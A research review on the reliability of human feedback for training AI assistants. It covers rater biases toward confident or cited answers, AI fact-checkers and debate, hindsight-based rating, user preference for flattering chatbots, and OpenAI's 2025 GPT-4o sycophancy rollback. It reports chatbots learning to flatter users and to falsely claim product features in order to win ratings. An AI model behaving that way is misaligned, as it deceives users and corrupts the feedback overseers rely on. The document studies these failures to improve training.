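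*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports a series of fact-checking experiments at Google DeepMind. Unassisted raters were right 75.1 percent of the time in a first round and 82.7 percent in a later one. Each rating took about 2.4 minutes in the first round and about 4.6 in the later one, though the later figure includes raters who had AI help. Many raters had also gained practice between the rounds, so the improvement can't be attributed to the extra time.

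An experiment could separate the effects of time and sources by randomly assigning raters 3, 10 or 30 minutes for the same comparisons, with or without access to sources. Extra time probably helps little without sources, because a rater can only reread a confidently stated falsehood.

### How confidence misleads raters

A rater who can't check a claim may go by how sure the answer sounds. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested this by instructing models to answer either assertively or cautiously, and hiding the instruction from raters. They then checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error to estimate the true error rate.

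Raters missed many factual errors, especially in assertive answers. They also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers' own check found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers acknowledge that their check was not strictly unbiased.

Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. This could mean that raters reward an assertive tone, or that good answers seem more assertive to them. In a separate part of the study, factual errors lowered overall scores much less than refusals did.

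Asking about correctness separately does not fully solve the problem. Hosking and colleagues included some answers that belonged to a different question. Raters correctly marked these as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in them, even though their instructions were to judge facts regardless of the question. Their bad overall impression of the answers had affected their judgment of the facts, and a good impression could presumably lead raters to overlook false claims.

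Length is another cue. *JudgmentBench* (2026) estimates that length could account for about two-thirds of raters' tendency to prefer better work. The estimate depends on a modelling assumption, and better work may be longer for good reasons.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) checked four preference datasets, one of them synthetic, for a bias toward confident language and found that raters instead disliked expressions of uncertainty. They chose answers with phrases such as "I think" about 9 percent less often than plain statements, and answers with emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain" slightly less often. The comparison doesn't show whether the uncertainty was justified.

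A reward model trained on these datasets penalised doubt heavily. When the researchers gave it only the opening of an answer to a question about a capital city, plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and doubtful ones −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and doubtful openings means the plain one would win more than 99 percent of the time. The model's scores aren't directly comparable with the raters' judgements, because raters judged whole answers, but together they suggest how a mild dislike of doubt could become a strong penalty.

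Such a penalty matters because readers take plain statements as confident ones. In a trivia game with 25 participants, people relied on an AI's plain statements about 90 percent of the time, nearly as often as on emphatic ones. When the AI expressed doubt, they looked up the answer themselves about 90 percent of the time. A model that learns to stop expressing doubt therefore removes the signal that prompts people to check.

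### Quoted evidence

A rater who has the relevant passage can rely less on tone. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) built a model that searched the web, saved extracts from the pages it read and cited them in its answers. They included the references so that raters could judge accuracy without doing their own research, which the researchers considered difficult and subjective. Raters compared about 21,500 pairs of answers, following instructions that stressed relevance, coherence and support from trustworthy references. They also gave other ratings, but training used only their overall choice between the two answers.

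Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, made the check narrower. Their model, GopherCite, had to give a word-for-word quote from a web page with each answer, and the software could block any quote that did not match the page. Raters answered two questions before choosing between answers:

- Is the answer plausible? It has to be a reasonable, on-topic reply, as in a conversation.
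- Is it supported? The quote must be enough "to convince you that the whole answer is true".

Raters had to mark an answer as unsupported if they needed more information to be convinced or knew that the answer was false. Only raters who matched the researchers' own choices at least 85 percent of the time on a test set could produce training data. For Sparrow, Glaese and colleagues had the model write a search query, retrieve a fragment of a page and answer with that fragment in its context. The interface could then show the rater the same fragment as evidence.

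"Supported" is a weaker standard than "true". Suppose an assistant says that the Great Wall of China is visible from space and quotes a travel site that says so. The quote is genuine and supports the answer, so a rater who doesn't know the claim is false should mark it as supported. GopherCite did not screen out untrustworthy sites, and it sometimes chose misleading passages even from good ones. Its answers were both plausible and supported 80 percent of the time on one set of factual questions, but Menick and colleagues caution that a supported claim can still be false. WebGPT's answers were true 75 percent of the time on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions.

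A rating form should therefore also ask whether the source page is reliable and whether the text around the quote changes its meaning. Answering these questions takes longer, which partly defeats the purpose of showing a short extract. These projects mainly measured how good the models' answers became, so they don't show how much the quotes improved raters' accuracy.

### Experts judge citations by their looks

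*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, published in August 2026, examined how citations relate to domain experts' choices between AI answers to scientific questions. It used 12,249 comparisons by 102 researchers from the SciArena dataset, and 169 from the ResearchQA dataset by raters from a pool of 31 who had PhDs or were working towards them. Raters in both datasets could consult the cited sources.

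The study used a regression to estimate how each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, with length and content held constant. For SciArena, the regression also gave each model its own baseline, because a strong model that cited many sources could otherwise make wide citation look more attractive than it was. Citation diversity measures how evenly an answer spreads its citations over different sources. An answer that cites one paper ten times scores 0, and an answer that cites five papers twice each scores about 2.3.

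| Feature, when higher by one standard deviation | SciArena | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| Citation diversity | +1.8 points | +11.7 points |
| Number of citations | −3.5 points | −6.5 points |
| Mismatches between text and reference list | not measured | −10.1 points |

Experts favoured varied sources but fewer citations overall. They also penalised reference lists that didn't match the text, which is sensible, though a rater can spot a mismatch without opening any of the papers. The study concludes that even experts fall back on lazy or heuristic judgments of citations. That is plausible, and it fits the earlier finding that Anthropic's crowdworkers rewarded web links that did not work. But the data are only correlational. An answer that draws on many sources may be better, and the analysis did not track which papers the raters opened.

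The recommended remedies are a rubric for judging citations and a tool that shows raters the key passage of each source. The study's four AI judges were given only the citations and could not open them, yet in SciArena all four favored more diverse citations by 5 to 7.5 points.

### An AI fact-checker beside the rater

Jain and colleagues tested the effect of having an AI find the evidence. They used 1,918 sentences from Gemini's replies to users, each carefully labeled by people as "accurate" or "inaccurate". Their AI fact-checker splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotes, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. It does this 50 times per sentence and takes the most common verdict, using the share of runs that agree as its confidence.

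Raters recruited on Prolific were right 75.1 percent of the time on their own, and a majority vote raised this to 80.6 percent. The AI was right 87.7 percent of the time. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62 percent or lower, the AI was right only 60.5 percent of the time, while the raters' majority vote was right 71.3 percent of the time. Using the raters' verdict for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent.

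The researchers then split raters into groups and showed each one a different part of the fact-checker's output. The table gives each group's accuracy on the 280 hard sentences.

| What raters saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotes, reasoning and verdict | 86% | significantly worse than no help |
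| The same, plus the AI's confidence | 84% | significantly worse than no help |

Only the search results with selected quotes significantly improved overall accuracy, from about 69 to 73 percent. Search results without quotes made no clear difference. Showing raters the AI's reasoning and verdict helped most when the AI was right, but raters also followed the AI when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Warning raters that the information could mislead them did not prevent them from following the AI's mistakes.

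Research gives reason for caution about written critiques, in which a model lists an answer's flaws for the rater. According to Jain and colleagues' summary, a critique-writing model called CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than the model alone. Models that catch more real flaws also tend to invent more false ones. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind, warns that raters who get a persuasive explanation may always defer to the assistant.

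By the third round of experiments, the more practised raters no longer gained anything from the quotes, and the full output with confidence scores cut their odds of a right answer by about 27 percent. The study's best result, 91.3 percent, came from adding quotes to the division of labour between raters and AI, and was two points above the 89.3 percent reached with unassisted raters. Part of that gain probably came from practice, because the assisted ratings were collected later and some of the raters had taken part before. In the third round, the same division of labour reached 90.3 percent with no help for raters.

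The raters in these experiments judged single sentences, not whether an answer should have corrected a user. To test resistance to sycophancy, researchers would have to show raters the quotes alongside mixed pairs.

### The extra work of saying no

In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had written these suggestions themselves and planted the errors. They randomly decided whether a participant who rejected a figure also had to enter the right one.

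People who had to enter a correction rejected fewer figures. They accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer right ones, so overall accuracy did not suffer. When collecting preference data, a form that demands a source only when the rater disagrees with an answer could similarly discourage disagreement, because it makes agreeing easier. Asking for a source with either verdict would even out the work.

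Participants with a more favourable attitude to AI accepted more wrong suggestions and were less accurate. A bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants made no clear difference. Every participant saw suggestions, so the experiment can't show whether people would have done better without them.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues allowed much more AI help for the Skywork reward models but left the decision to the rater. Raters could search the web and consult leading AI assistants and specialised models for mathematics or code. They checked programs by having an AI run them. The rules strictly prohibited raters from relying entirely on an AI. But the researchers measured only reward-model scores, not the raters' accuracy or how often raters followed a wrong assistant.

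Their results suggest that human checking still helped. In another comparison, filtering new data with AI judges alone improved the reward model by 0.1 points, which could be due to chance, while human checking improved it by 2.3 points. Showing the AI judges similar examples that people had already labelled recovered 0.9 points.

### Two models arguing

In a debate, a different AI argues for each answer and the rater decides which answer is right. Each AI is meant to expose the other's errors, so that the rater does not depend on one persuasive AI.

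*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 507 people, using claims about unfamiliar science and technology, such as US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. About half the participants began with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Every participant chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The debaters had three turns of up to 100 words each.

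Accuracy in the debate group rose significantly, from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. In another group, a single AI adviser argued for one statement, which was right in half the sessions, and accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. But the debate group started lower. Each group also had fewer than a hundred people, and the gap of about nine points between their final scores could be chance. The debate group's final accuracy was also not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing.

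Combining several raters' choices after the debate raised accuracy to 62.5 percent with a simple vote and 65.3 percent when more confident raters counted for more. Letting raters discuss the debate did not improve accuracy. Across the groups that read debates about the claim they were judging, accuracy was 61.3 percent overall but 74 percent when raters stated a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. A company could record raters' confidence and send low-confidence judgments for checking.

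Earlier results are mixed. Carro and colleagues describe studies in which debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see, and others in which short debates did not help. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges reached 70.1 percent accuracy after debates on disputed factual claims, and debate again did better than a single adviser. However, Jain and colleagues also showed raters two opposing versions of the fact-checker's output, and the raters did no better than without help, whether the AI's own verdict was right or wrong. They may have ignored both versions. They could also do their own online research, so a one-round debate may have given them little new information.

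Debate therefore looks safer than a single adviser, but there is less evidence that it makes raters accurate. It also doesn't justify letting a weaker AI do the judging. With the same debates, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85 to 90 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 percent, although the fall could be due to chance.

### When a vote should give way

Some questions, such as whether a program works, can be answered without raters' opinions. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, two raters' verdicts had a correlation of 0.63 with each other, but only 0.49 with whether the program worked. A full set of tests is more reliable, provided it covers unusual inputs, because the same study shows how a model can learn to pass a few simple tests. Raters can still judge whether the code is readable and the explanation clear.

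In mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. A person then only has to confirm that the formal statement matches the question, which is usually much less work than following the proof.

Other questions need a domain expert. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people caught 82 percent of figures with a wrong digit, but only 31 percent of errors that required understanding the accounting rules. Majority voting would lower the second rate, because if five independent raters each have a 31 percent chance of catching an error, a majority will catch it only about 18 percent of the time. Nakano and colleagues note that checking an answer without references often takes expertise, even with a search engine.

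Ordinary raters are still the right judges of matters such as which tone they prefer. Many answers involve both fact and preference. A reply to someone with flu may be kind in tone but wrong about antibiotics, so a doctor could check the medical claim first, and ordinary raters could then choose between the accurate replies.

### What a careful judgment costs

Few projects publish their full costs, but several report times or pay. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) timed 21 raters and found that a simple choice took just under a minute. Explaining their reasoning aloud afterwards brought the total to about six minutes. In *PlaylistEval* (2026), people compared answers about long videos, with median times of 7 to 11 minutes and average pay of $8.23 an hour. If those times are per comparison, each comparison cost about $1 to $1.50 in pay.

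| Judgment | Time | Pay per judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Choose between two answers (*PERSONAJUDGE*) | just under 1 minute | – |
| Check a figure in a table (Beck and colleagues) | about 1 minute | about £0.20 |
| Fact-check a sentence without help (Jain and colleagues) | about 2.4 minutes | – |
| Judge an answer about a long passage (Wen and colleagues) | 3 minutes | $1.50 if wrong, $3 if right |
| Choose between two answers and explain aloud (*PERSONAJUDGE*) | about 6 minutes | – |
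| Judge a program (Wen and colleagues) | about 9 minutes | $1 to $9 |

In a fact-checking study in *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), raters spent most of their time on the overall verdict, for which they had to supply a web address. Rating their confidence took 1.7 seconds on average, and rating correctness took 3. These tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but finding evidence clearly takes the most time. Adding more scales to a form adds little time, though an answer given in two seconds may not reflect much thought.

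A company can save money by sending people only the cases an AI is unsure about. In the Google DeepMind experiments, those were 280 of 1,918 sentences, which would cut human work by about 85 percent. But judging by the reported accuracy figures, the AI got about 125 of the other 1,638 sentences wrong, and no rater would have seen them. The company would have to spend some of the savings on random checks of the verdicts the AI was sure about.

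## Experiments on users: approval now and results later

Unlike most paid fact-checkers, users often have a stake in the answer because they ask assistants about their own quarrels, purchases and plans. They may approve of advice that later serves them badly. Some researchers test this by assigning people to a flattering or a candid chatbot and comparing the ratings. Others delay the rating until users have seen how the advice turned out.

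### Do people like being told they are right?

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two experiments on personal disputes. In the first, 804 people imagined they had written a post on a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the writer of each post to be in the wrong. Participants then read an AI reply that either took the writer's side or agreed with the forum. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had told the chatbot to treat the participant's actions either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as the opposite.

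In both experiments, participants rated the quality of the sycophantic replies about 9 percent higher and their likelihood of using the AI again 13 percent higher. But the same replies made them less willing to repair the relationship, by 28 percent in the imagined disputes and 10 percent in the real ones. The researchers measured this willingness by asking participants whether they should apologise, do something to make things better and change something about themselves.

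The journal version (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) adds an experiment with 801 people. Across all three experiments, participants rated the quality of sycophantic replies 9 to 15 percent higher. In the new one, sycophantic replies reduced willingness to repair the relationship by 21 percent, whether participants thought a person or an AI had written them. When participants wrote a message to the other person in the dispute, 75 percent apologised or admitted fault after a critical reply, compared with 50 percent after a sycophantic one.

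These experiments compared flattering replies with replies that condemned the user. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and they found that people often read neutral replies as approval. Their results therefore show that people prefer approval to condemnation, but not how people would rate a balanced reply.

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) asked 500 people to describe a personal situation and discuss it briefly with three unlabelled chatbots. The sycophantic chatbot affirmed the user's views, the neutral one presented several perspectives without taking a side, and the third raised counterarguments. When asked which they would most like to continue talking to, 54.6 percent chose the sycophantic chatbot, compared with the 33.3 percent expected by chance.

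People who chose the sycophantic chatbot tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. In a separate experiment with 391 people, the sycophantic chatbot scored 0.54 standard deviations higher than the neutral one on emotional support and 0.73 higher on making people feel valued. On practical information, the difference was 0.07 and could be due to chance. A single overall vote would hide this contrast, so feeling understood and getting useful advice should be scored separately, like helpfulness and correctness.

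### When extra flattery gains nothing

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, got a different result. They gave 1,510 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as dividing a budget, forecasting a company's earnings or sharing money with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning and then decided, sometimes without help and sometimes after talking to a chatbot. Half of the chatbots had an extra instruction to help people feel confident in that leaning. The instruction raised the share of the chatbot's arguments that supported the user's leaning from 62 to 77 percent.

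Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for the same chatbot again, although that difference could be due to chance. These effects are small. By comparison, using GPT-5.2 instead of the older GPT-4o raised usefulness ratings by 0.18 points.

The effect on decisions was easier to see. Talking to the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap between people who initially leaned in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations, and it made answers more accurate on tasks with a right answer. The more sycophantic chatbot narrowed the gap by only 0.03 standard deviations, indistinguishable from zero. The ratings differed in the right direction, but only slightly, even though the more sycophantic chatbot didn't measurably change people's minds.

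Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, help reconcile these findings. They assigned 200 people to one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini and had them discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. One version had no special instructions. Another was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement but stay respectful. The other two were sycophantic, one mildly and one strongly.

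People rated the accuracy-first version lower than the ordinary one for satisfaction (3.76 against 4.41 out of 5) and trust (3.73 against 4.26), and found it less respectful. But the sycophantic versions did no better than the ordinary one on any of these measures. With only about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a small gain.

| Experiment | Subject | More agreeable chatbot | Compared with | Approval of the more agreeable chatbot |
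|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Personal conflicts | Takes the user's side | Condemns the user | Quality rated 9 to 15% higher |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Personal dilemmas | Affirms the user | Neutral or challenging | 54.6% chose it out of three |
| Naveed and Fain | Policy questions | Ordinary version | Puts accuracy first | Higher |
| Naveed and Fain | Policy questions | Sycophantic versions | Ordinary version | No clear difference |
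| Conlon and Schwardmann | Mostly economic decisions | Told to boost confidence | Ordinary version | Slightly lower |

### What explains the conflict

Most of the difference in results comes from the level of agreement used for comparison. People rated a chatbot lower when it agreed with them less than usual, but little or no higher when it agreed more than usual. The usual level is already high. Naveed and Fain's ordinary version matched users' stated views 72 to 80 percent of the time on tests where a neutral model would score about 50 percent. Conlon and Schwardmann sent standard opening messages to 54 other models, and every one gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it.

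The choice of model is a weaker explanation. Both Cheng and colleagues and Ibrahim and colleagues used GPT-4o, but Conlon and Schwardmann also used it for half of the conversations in their experiment.

The strength of the manipulation doesn't fully explain the results either. Conlon and Schwardmann changed one sentence of the instructions, so their small effect is unsurprising. But Naveed and Fain's strongly sycophantic version was extreme, and people still didn't like it better than the ordinary version. When a simulated user repeatedly argued for wrong answers to TruthfulQA questions, the sycophantic version's final accuracy was 8.7 percent, compared with 59.6 percent for the ordinary one. The human participants may have seen less of this behaviour because their conversations lasted only three or four exchanges. People can notice strong sycophancy when asked about it. In *The Social Sycophancy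 Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.3 standard deviations more sycophantic than restrained ones.

The topic probably affects how much candour lowers approval, since people want reassurance more in a quarrel with a friend than in a budgeting problem. But the accuracy-first version lost approval on policy questions too, so candour can also lower approval outside personal matters. None of these experiments tested the same chatbots on both kinds of topic, which would be the direct way to compare them.

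The wording of the question explains some of the difference between the results on being understood and being helped. It doesn't explain why Cheng and colleagues found people more willing to return to the sycophantic chatbot while Conlon and Schwardmann found them slightly less willing, since both studies asked about using it again.

How much people reward agreement may also depend on whether the problem is their own. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had 94 people rate AI replies to strangers' posts about distressing situations. Replies written as a friend endorsed the poster's view of events more often than replies written as a therapist, but raters found the two about equally helpful (2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4). This fits the conjecture that independent raters reward agreement less than people judging replies to their own words. However, the friend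 and the therapist differed much less than Cheng and colleagues' two chatbots, and raters often missed the endorsement. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the preference for sycophantic replies was no larger when people discussed their own conflicts than when they imagined someone else's.

The lower ratings for candour are the main problem for a company that wants a more candid assistant. Users may rate an assistant lower for flattering them less, even if they don't reward it for flattering them more. Part of the penalty could come from how a chatbot disagrees, since Naveed and Fain did not separate tone from agreement, and respect was among the ratings that fell most. But when Cheng and colleagues rewrote their replies in a warmer, more human voice, the quality ratings did not change significantly, so a more polite tone may not be enough to remove the penalty.

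### Moving the rating after the outcome

When users rate advice immediately, they have to guess how well it will work, and the advice itself influences the guess. Hindsight feedback avoids this by asking for the rating after the user has seen a real or simulated result. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, developed a version with simulated results, called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. In their main example, a customer wants a television with 8K resolution, a very sharp picture:

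1. The customer asks a chatbot about three televisions. The chatbot can see their full specifications, but the customer cannot.
2. The customer buys one of them or leaves without buying.
3. A simulator shows what happened next, for example that the television does not have 8K resolution.
4. Only then does the evaluator judge the service, by comparing two such episodes and choosing the better one.

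Training then proceeds as in ordinary RLHF, and the only change to the collection protocol is when the judgment takes place.

The difference between the two ratings can be written as two averages:

immediate rating ≈ sum of (user's belief in each outcome × value of that outcome)

hindsight rating ≈ sum of (simulator's probability of each outcome × value of that outcome)

The chatbot can raise the average approval rating by changing what users believe, but it has to change what they do to affect their average results later.

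Suppose the specifications do not give the resolution, and one in five such televisions has 8K. A television with 8K is worth 1 to the customer, one without it is worth −1, and leaving without buying is worth 0. If the chatbot falsely claims to know that the television has 8K, the customer might be 95 percent sure of it and expect a value of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. If the chatbot admits that it doesn't know, the customer leaves with 0. Immediate ratings therefore favour the false claim. Customers who buy the television actually get 0.20 − 0.80 = −0.60 on average, so ratings given in hindsight favour the honest answer.

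### What the simulator has to get right

The argument holds only if nothing the chatbot says can change what the simulator treats as fact. If the simulator's prompt includes the conversation and the simulator treats the claim about 8K as true, it will report a happy customer and the false claim will be rewarded again. Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of the prompt. That is easy when a table lists the features of every television, but it would be harder for advice about a family quarrel, where the user's account may be the only description of the facts.

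Liang and colleagues point out that the simulator doesn't have to be perfectly accurate for this to work, because the chatbot can't influence the simulator's errors and so gains nothing by misleading the user about them. But large errors can still reward bad advice. If the simulator wrongly assumed that 60 percent of the unspecified televisions had 8K, buying one would appear to be worth 0.20 on average, and the chatbot would again do better by persuading the customer to buy. Likewise, a simulator that contains a popular misconception, such as the idea that antibiotics cure flu, would reward answers that repeat it.

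Feedback given in hindsight also rewards good results, which is slightly different from rewarding true statements. A chatbot could steer a customer to the best television by lying about the others, and the customer would have no reason to complain. To reward truthfulness, someone still has to check what the chatbot said.

### Shopping, restaurants and courses

Liang and colleagues tested the method on shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses. Every test case had three options, each with a price and eight features. They scored the user's decision with a measure they call true utility:

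- 0 if the user chose nothing
- −1 if the chosen option failed the user's requirement
- the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, if the chosen option met the requirement

If two televisions have 8K and cost $800 and $1,000, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and buying the other scores 0.8.

The chatbots were two small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, was used in place of people throughout the training. It simulated the users and the outcomes and made the preference judgments, with 10,000 training comparisons for each setting. The training results are therefore based on feedback from simulated customers, and real customers might be more suspicious or harder to please.

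In the shopping experiment, training on immediate ratings steadily raised satisfaction while true utility fell below zero, so customers would have been better off buying nothing. The chatbot learned to say that products had features they lacked. Training on hindsight ratings raised both satisfaction and true utility, and utility ended above zero. The restaurant and course experiments showed the same contrast.

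The researchers then tested two trained shopping chatbots on 200 people. Participants received a requirement, asked about the products and decided whether to buy. They rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 right away, and again after the buyers learned whether the product met the requirement. Buyers could then keep or return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
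|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that collected only the first rating would have found the two chatbots almost equal, with a trivial lead for the one that misled customers. People's first ratings correlated significantly with how well their decisions turned out for the chatbot trained on hindsight, but not for the misleading one.

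This is the strongest evidence for delaying the rating, but it comes from a favourable case. The study used only ten shopping scenarios, each requirement could be checked, and the researchers told buyers the truth. People who bought nothing got no new information, so they might not have blamed a chatbot that wrongly talked them out of a suitable product. Liang and colleagues also trained a chatbot on fuller hindsight, where the evaluator saw all the outcome information, and satisfaction and utility then matched closely.

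They also tested whether the training, which covered only shopping, helped on other subjects. The hindsight model answered TruthfulQA's questions about common falsehoods more accurately than the model trained on immediate ratings. On TrustLLM, another set of tests, its average score for avoiding invented facts was 0.50, compared with 0.43 for the immediate-feedback model and 0.44 for the original model. Sycophancy scores, where lower is better, changed less. The hindsight model scored 0.667, the immediate-feedback model 0.700 and the original model 0.685. Hindsight training clearly reduced false optimism about products, but there is much less evidence that it stops a model from agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs.

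### Using real outcomes

A company with real users could measure real outcomes instead of simulating them. It could send a follow-up question, such as "Did you talk to your sister, and how did it go?" It could also ask users to rate their regret, with a question such as "Knowing what you know now, would you take this advice again?" For some tasks, it could instead use logged outcomes, such as whether the customer returned the product or the program passed its tests.

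Each of these methods loses some users, probably not at random. Suppose 60 of 100 people regret following a piece of advice. If 10 percent of them answer the follow-up and 30 percent of the satisfied users do, the company receives 6 complaints and 12 favourable reports, and estimates the regret rate at 33 percent instead of 60. In a three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 15.7 percent of the people assigned to a chatbot failed to complete all 12 sessions, even though they were paid and could earn a bonus. The dropout rate was similar for sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, which is reassuring for that study. But ordinary users have much less reason to reply. Logged outcomes avoid this problem where they exist.

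Luck is harder to remove. If good advice works 60 percent of the time and bad advice works 50 percent of the time, and a company compares one user who got each, the bad advice would come out ahead in 40 percent of the comparisons that don't tie. The company would need nearly 400 outcomes for each kind of advice to tell them apart reliably. A simulator has an advantage because it can run the same decision many times and average the results.

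Real outcomes are also slow to appear. The effects of career advice may take years to show, and by then the company will have replaced the model that gave it. This method therefore suits decisions whose results appear within hours or days. Collecting outcomes can also intrude on people's privacy, since the company has to connect a conversation with what the person later bought, did or suffered. It would need explicit consent for anything involving health or relationships, and people who consent may differ from those who don't.

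The most serious problem for sycophancy is that some users never learn they were misled. Most people recover from flu without treatment, so a user who takes antibiotics because the assistant wrongly said they would help, and feels better a week later, will probably thank the assistant. Someone who follows flattering advice in a quarrel and loses a friend may conclude that the friend was unreasonable.

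This can happen even without a false statement. In an experiment in Batista and Griffiths's *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover a hidden rule about numbers. An ordinary chatbot tended to give examples that fitted the user's current guess, much like a chatbot told to confirm it. Of the people who instead saw random examples of the true rule, 29.5 percent discovered it, nearly five times the rate among those who used the ordinary chatbot.

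### Is long-term satisfaction a better target?

If immediate approval is misleading, a company might use satisfaction over weeks or months instead. Ibrahim and colleagues partly tested this by assigning 1,364 people to a chatbot that was sycophantic, neutral or challenging, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it 12 times over three weeks. The researchers chose topics where the user was considering something questionable, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so uncritical support could do harm.

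Throughout the three weeks, people with the sycophantic chatbot found their conversations more helpful than people with the other two did, and their sense of being understood grew. They also reported slightly lower satisfaction with their real social lives than the neutral group (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they did not spend less time with other people. The difference in social satisfaction is small and comes from an exploratory measure, and three weeks may be too short for the effects of bad decisions to appear. Even so, a company that used continued satisfaction with the assistant as its target would have chosen the sycophantic chatbot.

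A delayed question such as "Are you still happy with the assistant?" can reward flattery for as long as the user enjoys it. It is harder for an assistant's pleasant tone to influence answers to questions about the decision, such as whether the user had to undo it or what it cost. But those answers still depend on the user knowing what went wrong. In the shopping study, people changed their ratings because the researchers told them that the product lacked what they needed. A company could similarly check the factual claims in a sample of old conversations, tell those users what it found and ask them to rate the advice again. The user with flu would learn that antibiotics do not work on viruses before deciding whether the assistant had been helpful.

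## Ratings from deployed assistants

Users of ChatGPT and Claude can rate a reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. They often do so before acting on the reply, so the rating often can't reflect how the advice turned out. The rater has usually written the prompt too, so this is author-coupled rating on a huge scale. In April 2025, OpenAI used these ratings to train an update to ChatGPT and then to help decide whether to release it.

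### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI published two accounts of the episode. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which VentureBeat (2025) dates to April 29, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In the second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on May 2, it described the training and the launch decision.

The rollout to users began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Complaints about flattery followed at once. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, that ChatGPT told one mocking user that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential as a business. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation). On Monday it began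 restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI builds such updates by testing many small training changes separately and then combining them. This one combined changes to how the model used feedback, memory and fresher data, among others. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback likely amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

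Separate tests can miss this. Suppose the primary signal scores a needed correction 0.4 higher than an agreeing answer, and three changes each reduce that lead by 0.15. The correction still leads by 0.25 after any one change, but the agreeing answer leads by 0.05 after all three.

Nobody has published a measurement of how much the thumbs reward contributed to the sycophancy. OpenAI called its assessment early and wrote only that each change "may have played a part". It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report more bluntly that OpenAI's teams found they had put too much weight on exchanges users liked. But they also report that the version OpenAI restored, from late March, was sycophantic too, which a reward added in April can't explain. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had complained about "the last couple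 of" updates, not just the last one.

### Why the launch tests looked good

Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. Its A/B test also looked good. The company gave a small number of users the new version and compared their thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage with those for the old one. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. No evaluation in the launch process measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged it. The company released the model because of the users' ratings, despite the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

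It is unclear whether the testers' warning was specifically about sycophancy. OpenAI said that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a discussion channel about sycophancy before the launch.

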